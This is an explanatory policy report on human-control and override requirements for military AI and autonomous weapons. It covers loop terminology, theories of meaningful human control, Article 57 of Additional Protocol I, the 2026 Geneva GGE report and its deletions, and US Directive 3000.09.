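# Human-control requirements for military AI and what must happen when they cannot be met

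## What human control of a weapon means

Human control of a weapon is people's ability to decide when and against whom it uses force, and to change that decision before it is too late. For decades, armed forces have let machines make parts of this decision, chiefly in guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim. AI lets software take over more of it, from picking out a vehicle in a video feed to choosing which vehicle to strike. Governments have discussed the consequences in Geneva since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports an emerging consensus in these talks that people must keep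 responsibility for the use of force, but no agreement on what this requires in practice.

The demand for human control goes by several names. Campaigners and many governments call for "meaningful human control", United States policy has used "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, and the Geneva talks have developed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These phrases don't specify what an officer should check, so someone has to turn them into control requirements, which are checkable conditions on supervision, response time or override that must hold while a system operates. An override is a human command that stops, changes or reverses what the system is doing. Which conditions are required depends on what control is for, and the theories differ on that.

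### Autonomous weapons, remotely operated weapons and decision support

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It fires when what its sensors detect matches a stored target profile, so the user does not know at activation exactly what it will strike, or when or where. With a remotely operated weapon, such as most armed drones, a person picks the target and fires through a communication link. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject.

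The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a finer scale. A 2019 report by Amoroso and Tamburrini, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, presents a slightly modified version. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and engineers. The last two columns match the scale's levels to the terms above and to the "loop" labels that come next.

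| Level | Who does what | Kind of system | Loop label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Remotely or directly operated weapon | In the loop |
| 2 | A program suggests targets; a person chooses among them | Decision support | In the loop |
| 3 | A program selects the target; a person must approve it before the attack | Decision support | In the loop |
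| 4 | A program selects and attacks; a person watches and can override or abort | Autonomous weapon under supervision | On the loop |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on goals that people set beforehand | Autonomous weapon without supervision | Out of the loop |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is smaller than it looks. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the person who approves targets rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. The hardware is the same in both cases, and only the quality of the person's deliberation differs.

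An operator can also switch a single weapon between levels of control. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships against missiles and aircraft since 1980, normally fires under direct human control. When more threats approach than a person can follow, the operator can turn on an automatic mode (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). It therefore makes more sense to apply the word "autonomous" to a mode of use than to a machine.

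Governments have defined autonomy in weapons differently. For a time, Britain's Ministry of Defence called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that this definition defers the whole subject to an undetermined future. A House of Lords committee found it inconsistent with international usage.

### In, on and out of the loop

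The loop is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A 1965 review for NASA classified control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch classified weapons in a similar way in 2012. With a human in the loop, a robot delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

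In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, traces this history and then asks the US Department of Defense to drop the loop vocabulary. The first of his four complaints is that a loop's boundaries are hard to fix and depend on who draws them. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but the same driver is on the loop if it covers only speed and distance to the car ahead.

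The labels also don't specify what the person must do. DiNapoli gives the example of the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that destroys rockets and mortar rounds in flight. A human operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. But a former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon to track and destroy the target, with barely enough time for a person to react. Some writers would say this operator is out of the loop.

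Focusing on the operator can hide faults that other people made much earlier. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli's last objection, which he calls perhaps the most fundamental, is that the labels place people relative to a machine, when war is a human affair. This objection is less useful than the other three to someone who has to write requirements.

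Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, wants to drop the labels for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks they hold autonomy back because they suggest continuous oversight in combat that even ordinary guided weapons lack. Officials still cite an "in the loop" requirement that the directive does not contain. DiNapoli favours a standard of meaningful human control and Horowitz rejects one, so their agreement about the labels carries some weight. The labels can still serve as shorthand for a person's position, but they fail as requirements because "a human on the loop" doesn't specify what that human can see or how many seconds there are to act.

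### Theories of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control means that people understand a system well enough, and can act on it soon enough, to be responsible for what it does. Its exact meaning is in dispute. The phrase appears in writing on robotic warfare as early as 2001–02, but it entered politics in 2013 through Article 36, a British disarmament organisation whose director, Richard Moyes, usually gets the credit for it. Article 36 wanted the law to require such control over individual attacks.

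Its 2013 paper named three necessary conditions, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reasons for proposing a particular object as a target. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In one thought experiment, a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The word "meaningful" excludes this case because the person fires every shot but has no control over anything that matters.

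In 2014, ICRAC went further and called for minimum standards of "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, active thought about the attack with enough time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting it. Horowitz and Scharre replied that such control has been rare in war, if it has existed at all. Commanders can redirect or abort some modern weapons in flight, but not a stone from a sling, and people have used weapons without a perfect live view of the target area since at least the catapult. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition excluding whole classes of long-accepted weapons does not capture what is new about autonomy.

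They worked in the other direction, from how people use weapons now. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and still makes an informed choice. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that people supervise without approving each shot. From such cases they drew three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
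2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training give people effective control over the weapon's use.

The third component places part of human control in the years before a weapon is fired. That is realistic, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who writes override requirements. Horowitz and Scharre held that a general duty to be able to abort or redirect a weapon after launch is neither feasible nor supported by precedent, so their components don't include one. Their historical argument is strong for projectiles, which fly for seconds or minutes towards a target that someone chose, but weaker for a machine that may search for hours.

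Amoroso and Tamburrini derive the roles a person must play from three objections to autonomous weapons. Such weapons may make mistakes about civilians that a competent soldier would catch, so a person must be there to prevent them. A strike may amount to a war crime for which no court could convict anyone, so someone must be in a position to answer for it. Many also hold that leaving a decision over life to a machine offends human dignity, so a moral agent must make that decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini later named these roles fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor.

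A person can fill one of these roles without filling the others. An officer who signs for a mission, for example, may be accountable for it but unable to prevent anything an hour later. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want all three roles filled in every use of a weapon, and they reject any single formula for doing so. Levels 1 and 2 of the scale would be the default. States could agree on exceptions in the form of if-then rules that account for the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. Level 4 might be enough for a system such as Phalanx that defends a site or vehicle with people in it. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would each call for more human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

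In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, at Delft University of Technology, proposed a different basis for the concept, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an act when they have "guidance control" over it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise the two conditions for guidance control. The mechanism behind the act must recognise and respond to reasons for and against it, especially strong ones, and the mechanism must be the actor's own. In the debate on machines, these conditions became tracking (of reasons) and tracing (of responsibility). A weapon that keeps firing at soldiers who have surrendered fails the tracking condition, whoever switched it on, because it does not respond to an overwhelming reason to stop. Even a weapon that behaves well fails the tracing condition if nobody who designed,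 ordered or activated it understood what it would do, because its conduct does not trace back to anyone who can properly answer for it.

On this account, a person can have meaningful control of a weapon without directly operating it, if the whole system of people and machines responds to the right reasons. This is why training and design count as control. But the account gives an inspector little to measure, and Liu and Xu themselves describe the concept as closer to a philosophy of control than to an actionable theory.

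### Where control can sit

Boulanin and colleagues turn the question into a practical one by sorting control measures according to what they act on.

Some measures restrict the weapon itself by limiting its types of target, the area and duration of its operation, and the number and effect of its munitions. They may also add a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself when it malfunctions or leaves its bounds. Other measures control the surroundings. For example, a navy may declare an exclusion zone, or an army may put up barriers and warning signs to keep civilians out. Under the last group of measures, people watch the system during use and can veto an attack, take over or switch the weapon off. To supervise effectively, they need constant awareness of the situation and time to intervene.

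All the measures are meant to compensate for the user not knowing exactly what the weapon will hit. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place of use and must exercise real judgement over the use of force. Because the measures share a purpose, more of one can sometimes make up for less of another.

When the Phalanx naval gun is in automatic mode against a salvo of missiles, human supervision is weak because the engagement runs faster than a person can judge each target. Strong limits can compensate, because they let the operator know nearly everything that matters before turning that mode on. An incoming missile is a military object by nature and will not become a civilian one in flight. The gun covers only the space close to the ship, the crew can confine automatic mode to the length of the attack, and on the open sea a navy can warn other traffic away.

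Suppose the same ship is near a busy air route, its target profile includes aircraft, and the crew leaves automatic mode on all day. An approaching aircraft's speed and course may not show whether it is hostile, and what the operator knew in the morning may no longer be true by noon. The supervisor has no more time than before, but the limits no longer guarantee that whatever fits the profile is a lawful target. The crew would have to restore that guarantee by narrowing the profile to missiles or shortening the period of automatic fire, or else have a person decide each shot.

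Limits set in advance can replace supervision only as long as the facts behind them do not change. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that supervision is necessary "in all but the most static and predictable targeting and conflict environments". They see hardly any room for substitution when the targets are people, because a fighter can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Human supervisors may also trust a machine too readily (automation bias), so supervision should not be the only safeguard either.

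### Each attack, or the decision to deploy

Article 36 and ICRAC call for human control over each individual attack. Boulanin and colleagues likewise hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use, because the law requires judgements about particular circumstances that nobody can make months ahead.

Horowitz thinks an informed decision by an accountable commander is enough for human control. He imagines a missile that flies into an area without communications, switches on its seeker and finds an enemy aircraft by itself. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but a commander authorised the force and an operator fired the missile, as with today's radar-guided missiles. In his view, the only difference is a smarter seeker. He applies the same argument to a harder case, uncrewed aircraft that hunt enemy bombers across a war zone under mission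 orders.

The two sides disagree about whether it matters that a person chose the particular target. A pilot today usually chooses it, while the person who launches Horowitz's missile does not. This difference is slight if the missile searches a patch of empty sky for a few seconds, but considerable for an aircraft on a long mission, because the commander's information becomes outdated while the machine continues to select targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar criticism of a Dutch proposal that located human control at the planning stage. They argue that the proposal gives little help with targets that appear during the operation and is most troubling where civilians are present.

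Even "each attack" is ambiguous. Some lawyers think an attack begins whenever the weapon detects or selects a target, so one flight may include dozens of attacks. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when the weapon is activated, because everything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. On their reading, control over each attack means control over each activation and how long it lasts, but not necessarily a human decision about each shot.

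Others doubt that the term can serve as a legal test. Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that without a definition it would become "an empty platitude", and China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that such concepts were rather general and needed clarification. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. She objects to each of Article 36's conditions, arguing that the law already requires the information, that a compulsory human action removes the speed that armies want from autonomy, and that accountability comes after the event and does not affect how the weapon behaves. She would look for control across the weapon's whole life, from the developer's choices to the planner's.

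The US government has long opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Heather Roff, who refined the concept with Moyes, now fears that people take it to mean physical control and so prefer older, more harmful weapons because a human pushes the button. DiNapoli answers that US practice already amounts to meaningful human control in targeting, though in scattered form.

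The phrase "meaningful human control" is vague, but the conditions used to define it are much less vague. A reviewer can find out whether the operator had the target on a screen, how long the stop command took and whether the weapon stayed inside its permitted area, even if the reviewer never settles whether control was "meaningful".

### When control lapses

A lapse of control is a period in which a system operates while at least one of its control requirements is unmet. A lapse often comes before an accident, but the two are different. For example, the rules for a ship's gun might require a trained operator at the console and a stop command that works within two seconds. If the operator leaves or the command takes five seconds, control has lapsed, even if the gun hits only missiles. A weapon can also strike the wrong target while every requirement is met, which suggests that the requirements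 were too weak.

The requirements have to specify when they apply. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon travelling to the target area may need less supervision than one that is armed and searching, so a planned gap in supervision during travel need not be a lapse. During the search, an enemy can make supervision impossible by jamming the communication link. Boulanin and colleagues advise planning for that case with a narrower range of targets and a fail-safe.

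Once human control has lapsed, a military can reduce the system's autonomy or suspend its use. With reduced autonomy, the system keeps operating, but humans make more of the decisions, or the system is limited to a smaller area, a narrower set of targets, a slower tempo or a shorter duration. The gun's crew might return to approving each shot, or allow automatic fire only against missiles. Suspension means that the crew stops using the system until stated conditions for resuming are met, such as a test showing that the stop command works again. This is broader than the duty under the law of armed conflict to cancel or suspend a particular attack when the target proves not to be military. That duty can arise even when the weapon and its operators are working as they should.

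## What international law and the Geneva talks require

No treaty in force has a rule for what a commander must do when control of a weapon lapses. The closest binding rule is the duty to call off an attack, which dates from 1977 and applies equally to howitzers and drones. In September 2026, the governments that meet in Geneva agreed on a nonbinding text specifically about autonomous weapons.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

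Additional Protocol I of 1977, which more than 170 states have joined, supplements the Geneva Conventions and protects civilians in wars between states. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. Under paragraph 2(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States, India and Türkiye are not parties, but the ICRC concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that every state has much the same duty, which requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

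The article does not mention a video feed or an abort command, and it is debatable whether it implies that someone must be able to notice the problem and stop the weapon. On a narrow reading it does not, because the duty starts when a fact becomes apparent, so a crew that learns nothing after launch has no duty to act. Armies have fired artillery shells, which cannot be recalled, under this article for almost fifty years.

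The narrow reading would reward an army for making itself unable to see what its weapons are about to hit. Other parts of Article 57 make that harder to do lawfully. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods. Suppose an army could fit a loitering munition with a camera and a stop command, but sends it without either to search for hours above a road that civilians use. It would struggle to show that it took every feasible precaution. Neither device is practical for a shell that lands within a minute, and the situation at the target has little time to change before it lands.

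Noticing that circumstances have changed during an attack and being able to stop it are separate abilities. Suppose a munition searches a valley for enemy armour for three hours, and a column of refugees enters after the first hour. An operator with a live picture will see the refugees. Without one, the attacking force may still learn of them from a patrol's radio report, and their presence has then become apparent. If the expected harm is now excessive, the commander must call off the attack, but cannot do so if the munition accepts no commands. A planner who expects traffic in the valley must therefore provide both a source of information and a means of stopping the attack, or shorten the search until traffic is unlikely to appear. This requirement is inferred from Article 57 as a whole and is not stated in any of its clauses.

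The argument also depends on how long an attack lasts. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, in which case the duty to cancel applies for all three hours. If each engagement is instead a separate attack, that duty applies only between the choice of a target and the impact, and the vaguer duty of constant care covers the rest of the search.

Even on the wide reading, whether Article 57 requires an attacker to stop depends on facts about the target and the expected harm, not on loss of control. If a navy loses its link to a weapon that is searching for a warship in an empty stretch of sea, the navy may have broken its own control requirement, but Article 57 does not require it to stop the attack.

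A lapse of control matters under Article 57 when a commander has relied on that control to keep the expected harm low. For example, a commander may approve an attack near a village because an operator will watch and abort it if civilians come close. If the abort command fails, the commander's estimate of the harm no longer holds, and the commander has to make a new one. If the harm now looks excessive, Article 57 requires the attack to stop. A lapse of control should therefore lead at least to a new assessment, and armed forces can require this without new law.

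### What the Geneva group adopted

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal sessions on this over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report early on 5 September 2026, after delegates had stopped the clock to keep the formal date at 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

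The report is not a treaty. France reminded the other delegations of this the day before adoption and added that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Officials writing control requirements can cite the report as evidence of what governments were able to accept, but not as the source of a duty.

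The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Decision-support software falls outside this description, so the draft offers little to a force that wants rules for such software.

Hours before adoption, the Chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25, the final version of this description. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on its primary function or intended purpose. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to fit even while the crew fires it by hand. The Chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". Officers have chosen a specific group when they have themselves picked out a particular formation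 of tanks and send munitions against it. If they instead order an attack on any tank in the valley, they have named only a category, and a weapon that chooses targets within it is still autonomous.

### Prohibitions and control measures

The December draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). These bans repeat existing law. The draft also bans using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of use, which is more useful for control requirements. A weapon that passes this test at sea may fail it in a town. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out this ban, paragraph 32 of the draft circulated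 in July 2026, as one that delegations had to keep.

For human control, the GGE on LAWS draft lists measures that states "should" take:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- assurance that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates;
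- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the system destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

The limits on target, time and place are easy to check, because an inspector can compare the mission order with the log. The measure on mission parameters needs more care. Under it, a munition ordered to hunt tanks north of a river could not cross the river or add lorries to its target list on its own. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the July version as an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. The December wording is weaker, since "significantly" leaves room for small changes and the draft does not define what counts as small. The Chair saw a similar problem elsewhere in the text. According to the United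 Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that he now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is hardly easier to test, so a force would do better to list the parameters that the software may never change.

The deactivation measure in the GGE on LAWS draft does not require an override. Because its options are joined by "and/or", a weapon that accepts no commands after launch would still satisfy the measure if it destroyed itself at the end of a set period. The draft also gives no figure for "timely". A person can stop a particular strike only if the command takes effect within the decision window, and a two-hour timer would not protect civilians who arrive after twenty minutes.

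The group rewrote much of this in its final week. The table shows what happened to the main provisions. The paragraph numbers also changed when the Chair deleted the old paragraph 34, so citations of draft paragraphs should include the draft's date.

| Provision in the drafts | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | The adopted report restricts such systems |
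| Duty not to manufacture, acquire or transfer such weapons | The Chair deleted it on 3 September |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The group changed it to "control and human judgment" |
| Use against military objects only | The July draft no longer contained it |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | France counted it among the absent elements after adoption |
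| Timely deactivation or self-deactivation | It was in the July draft; France and Human Rights Watch do not name it among the losses |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | The group cut all four |
| Review of weapons after modification | The group did not reach consensus |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the deletions and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening widely supported provisions. The final version also dropped the references to design and development, which matters especially for overrides because a commander cannot add a stop command that engineers did not build into the weapon. It narrowed the text from international law in general to humanitarian law and cut the mention of ethical considerations.

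The limit on mission parameters seems to have been dropped very late. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still stating its understanding that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised, including navigation and self-protection (United Nations transcript of that day's meeting). A week later, France listed limits on the system's changes to its mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. An armed force that wants this limit therefore has to impose it itself. Deactivation is on neither of the two lists, but that is only weak evidence that the clause on it survived, especially because Panama told the preparatory meeting that the report lacked some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control (United Nations transcript).

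The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" separates the word "human" from "control". Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript.

The talks have not settled the old dispute over whether people must control each attack or can exercise control at deployment. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reproduces questions that the Chair had put to delegations in 2025. One was whether people could, in some situations, exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. The adopted report apparently allows this, since Italy told the preparatory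 meeting that it recognises control and judgement "exercised directly or indirectly". Governments that rely mainly on limits set before launch can therefore accept the text, as can those that want a person at a screen to control each attack.

### When control lapses during use

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 has no rule for what a force must do if one of the control measures fails while the weapon is operating. It does not define a lapse, require forces to detect one, or provide a choice between reduced autonomy and suspension. The Chair's summary of the adopted report mentions no such rule either, and delegations are unlikely to have added one, since they spent the final week mostly on cuts.

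The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit still supports an argument that some lapses in control make continued use unlawful. For example, a weapon might be required to stay inside a two-kilometre perimeter while an operator supervises it by radio. If the radio fails but the perimeter holds, and the area contains only enemy armour, the users still know what the weapon could hit, and the ban need not apply. If instead its navigation drifts, so that nobody knows whether it is inside the perimeter, the users can no longer limit its effects, and continued use would fall under the ban. Whether continued use is unlawful after a lapse would therefore depend on which requirement failed and what the others still guarantee.

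This argument depends on reading "use" as the whole period of operation. A government that takes "use" to mean the act of launching could answer that the effects were predictable at launch, which is enough. The words "in the circumstances of their use" fit the first reading better but don't rule out the second.

The draft also requires states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents, but only those that may involve violations of humanitarian law. If an operator's stop command failed for ten minutes while a weapon was over an empty range, nobody would have to report that loss of control under the draft. A force should still want to record it, because the same fault could later occur over a town.

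### Where governments disagree

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control over how these weapons function is important for complying with humanitarian law, but that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and said that such weapons had big advantages for reducing the harm of war. In the same United Nations transcript, the United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. It wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions and specialist subgroups, for further work on how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice.

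Russia and the United States both accept that people must have a role, but neither accepted an international standard for that role in September. Russia rejected additional rules as unnecessary, while the United States discussed what it would take to develop an instrument, without specifying what kind.

China's short statement to the meeting supported the continuous development of rules within the Convention and a next mandate that everyone could accept. China was more specific in a 2022 working paper, where it called autonomous weapons "unacceptable" if they had a set of features that included the absence of human control throughout the task and the impossibility of terminating the weapon once started. A weapon with a working stop command would fall outside that category, so the Chinese ban would cover few systems that anyone is likely to build. However, China does treat the ability to terminate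 a weapon as part of what makes it acceptable.

India called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked for enough time to continue deliberations. It warned against stigmatising new technology, impeding legitimate research and creating parallel sets of rules in other forums. It also suggested that governments use the group to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. This could help with control requirements because, like the American proposal for voluntary exchanges, it would produce information about actual practice, which the talks have mostly lacked.

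Türkiye qualified its consent more than any other state. Before adoption, it said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument (United Nations transcript of 4 September). The statement does not bind anyone else, but the drafts support Türkiye's position on constant control, since they allow limits and self-deactivation to partly replace live supervision. In crowded or changing places, however, a force may be unable to comply with humanitarian law without live supervision.

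Human Rights Watch, among others, wanted much more. It has long called for a treaty that bans any autonomous weapon that by its nature operates without meaningful human control, whereas the Geneva bans depend on whether a weapon can comply with humanitarian law. Under an explicit ban, the absence of control would itself be the violation, but under the Geneva text an investigator would also have to show that the weapon's use could not comply with the law. In its September statement to the group, Human Rights Watch nevertheless urged states to adopt the draft and leave a ban on weapons that target people for later negotiations.

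The ICRC asked for two additions to the text. The first would have banned autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, because fighters may be wounded or surrendering, and it fears the weapons will spread to policing and crime. The second would have limited autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This would give a supervisor fewer changes to notice. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning and a civilian object again by the afternoon, but a tank's status does not change in this way. France and Human Rights Watch do not mention either addition in their accounts of the adopted report, and the ICRC had called the text sufficient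 for starting negotiations even without them.

### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The group's report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch cites a count by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, that 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules by then, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. That is a majority, but the parties decide by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate.

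The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The parties committed to two more years of work but not to binding rules, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blamed the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

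No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The Assembly's next resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that both international human rights law and humanitarian law apply to these weapons. That is a wider scope than the Geneva group settled on nine months later. The Assembly's disarmament committee took up a successor, draft resolution L.37, in 2026. Such resolutions show how many governments want rules, but they cannot oblige an armed force to fit an override or stop using a weapon.

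### The Political Declaration on military AI

The most direct international wording on switching a system off is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched outside the UN in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia were not among them. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers military AI in general, including the decision-support software that falls outside the Geneva text.

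States that endorse the declaration commit to having safeguards against failures of military AI, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", when systems show unintended behaviour. The Geneva drafts do not pair detection with response in this way. Under the declaration, a force that can switch a system off but cannot detect that it is misbehaving would have only part of the safeguards described.

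The commitment, though, covers only unintended behaviour by the system. The declaration applies if software starts to label ambulances as military trucks, but it does not obviously apply if the software works as designed and its only trained operator has left the console, even though control has lapsed. The words "for example" also leave the response open. A government could meet the commitment by deactivating the system, disengaging it from one attack or returning its decisions to people. The declaration has no test for choosing among these, so each government that endorsed it has to supply one in its own military rules.

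## What national military rules require

An armed force's own rules apply more directly to the people who build and fire its weapons than anything governments have agreed in Geneva. In the United States, the main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without an act of Congress, and in June 2026 the President told the Pentagon to do so. If a weapon cannot complete an attack as its commander intended, the directive allows two responses, which roughly correspond to suspension and reduced autonomy, but it has no test for choosing between them.

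### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank targets and steer the munition. The operator may select a specific group of targets but not a general class. The Chair of the Geneva group made the same distinction in September 2026.

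The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed drones, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore covers a weapon's built-in software for suggesting or ranking targets, but seems not to cover a separate program that recommends targets to a headquarters.

The central requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *Noteworthy*, a clause-by-clause commentary, that the revision left this wording unchanged. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

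Even officers who work with autonomous weapons have misread US policy on them. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that existing policy required a person within the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls him "simply wrong".

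For writing control requirements, the directive's glossary is more useful than its central requirement. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. The directive sets no limit in seconds, so the time allowed depends on how soon the weapon could cause unacceptable damage. Suppose a gun guarding an airbase could hit a friendly helicopter four seconds after choosing it as a target. If the operator's stop command takes ten seconds to work, the gun is not operator-supervised under the directive's definition, however closely the operator watches the screen.

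### Testing, operator interface and training

Most of the human control the directive requires comes before anyone uses the weapon. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. When they change the software after the first operational tests, they must check again that the critical safety features work. A stop command needs retesting even if no engineer has changed it, because a new target-recognition program may slow the whole system down.

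In 2012 these measures had to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. Since 2023 they have had to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test programme can rule out every failure, but someone then has to decide how much confidence is enough. The directive sets no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability itself. It leaves that work to the oversight of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who is also responsible for turning the policy into "concrete, testable requirements", together with the department's chief AI officer where AI is involved. Under the directive's definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.

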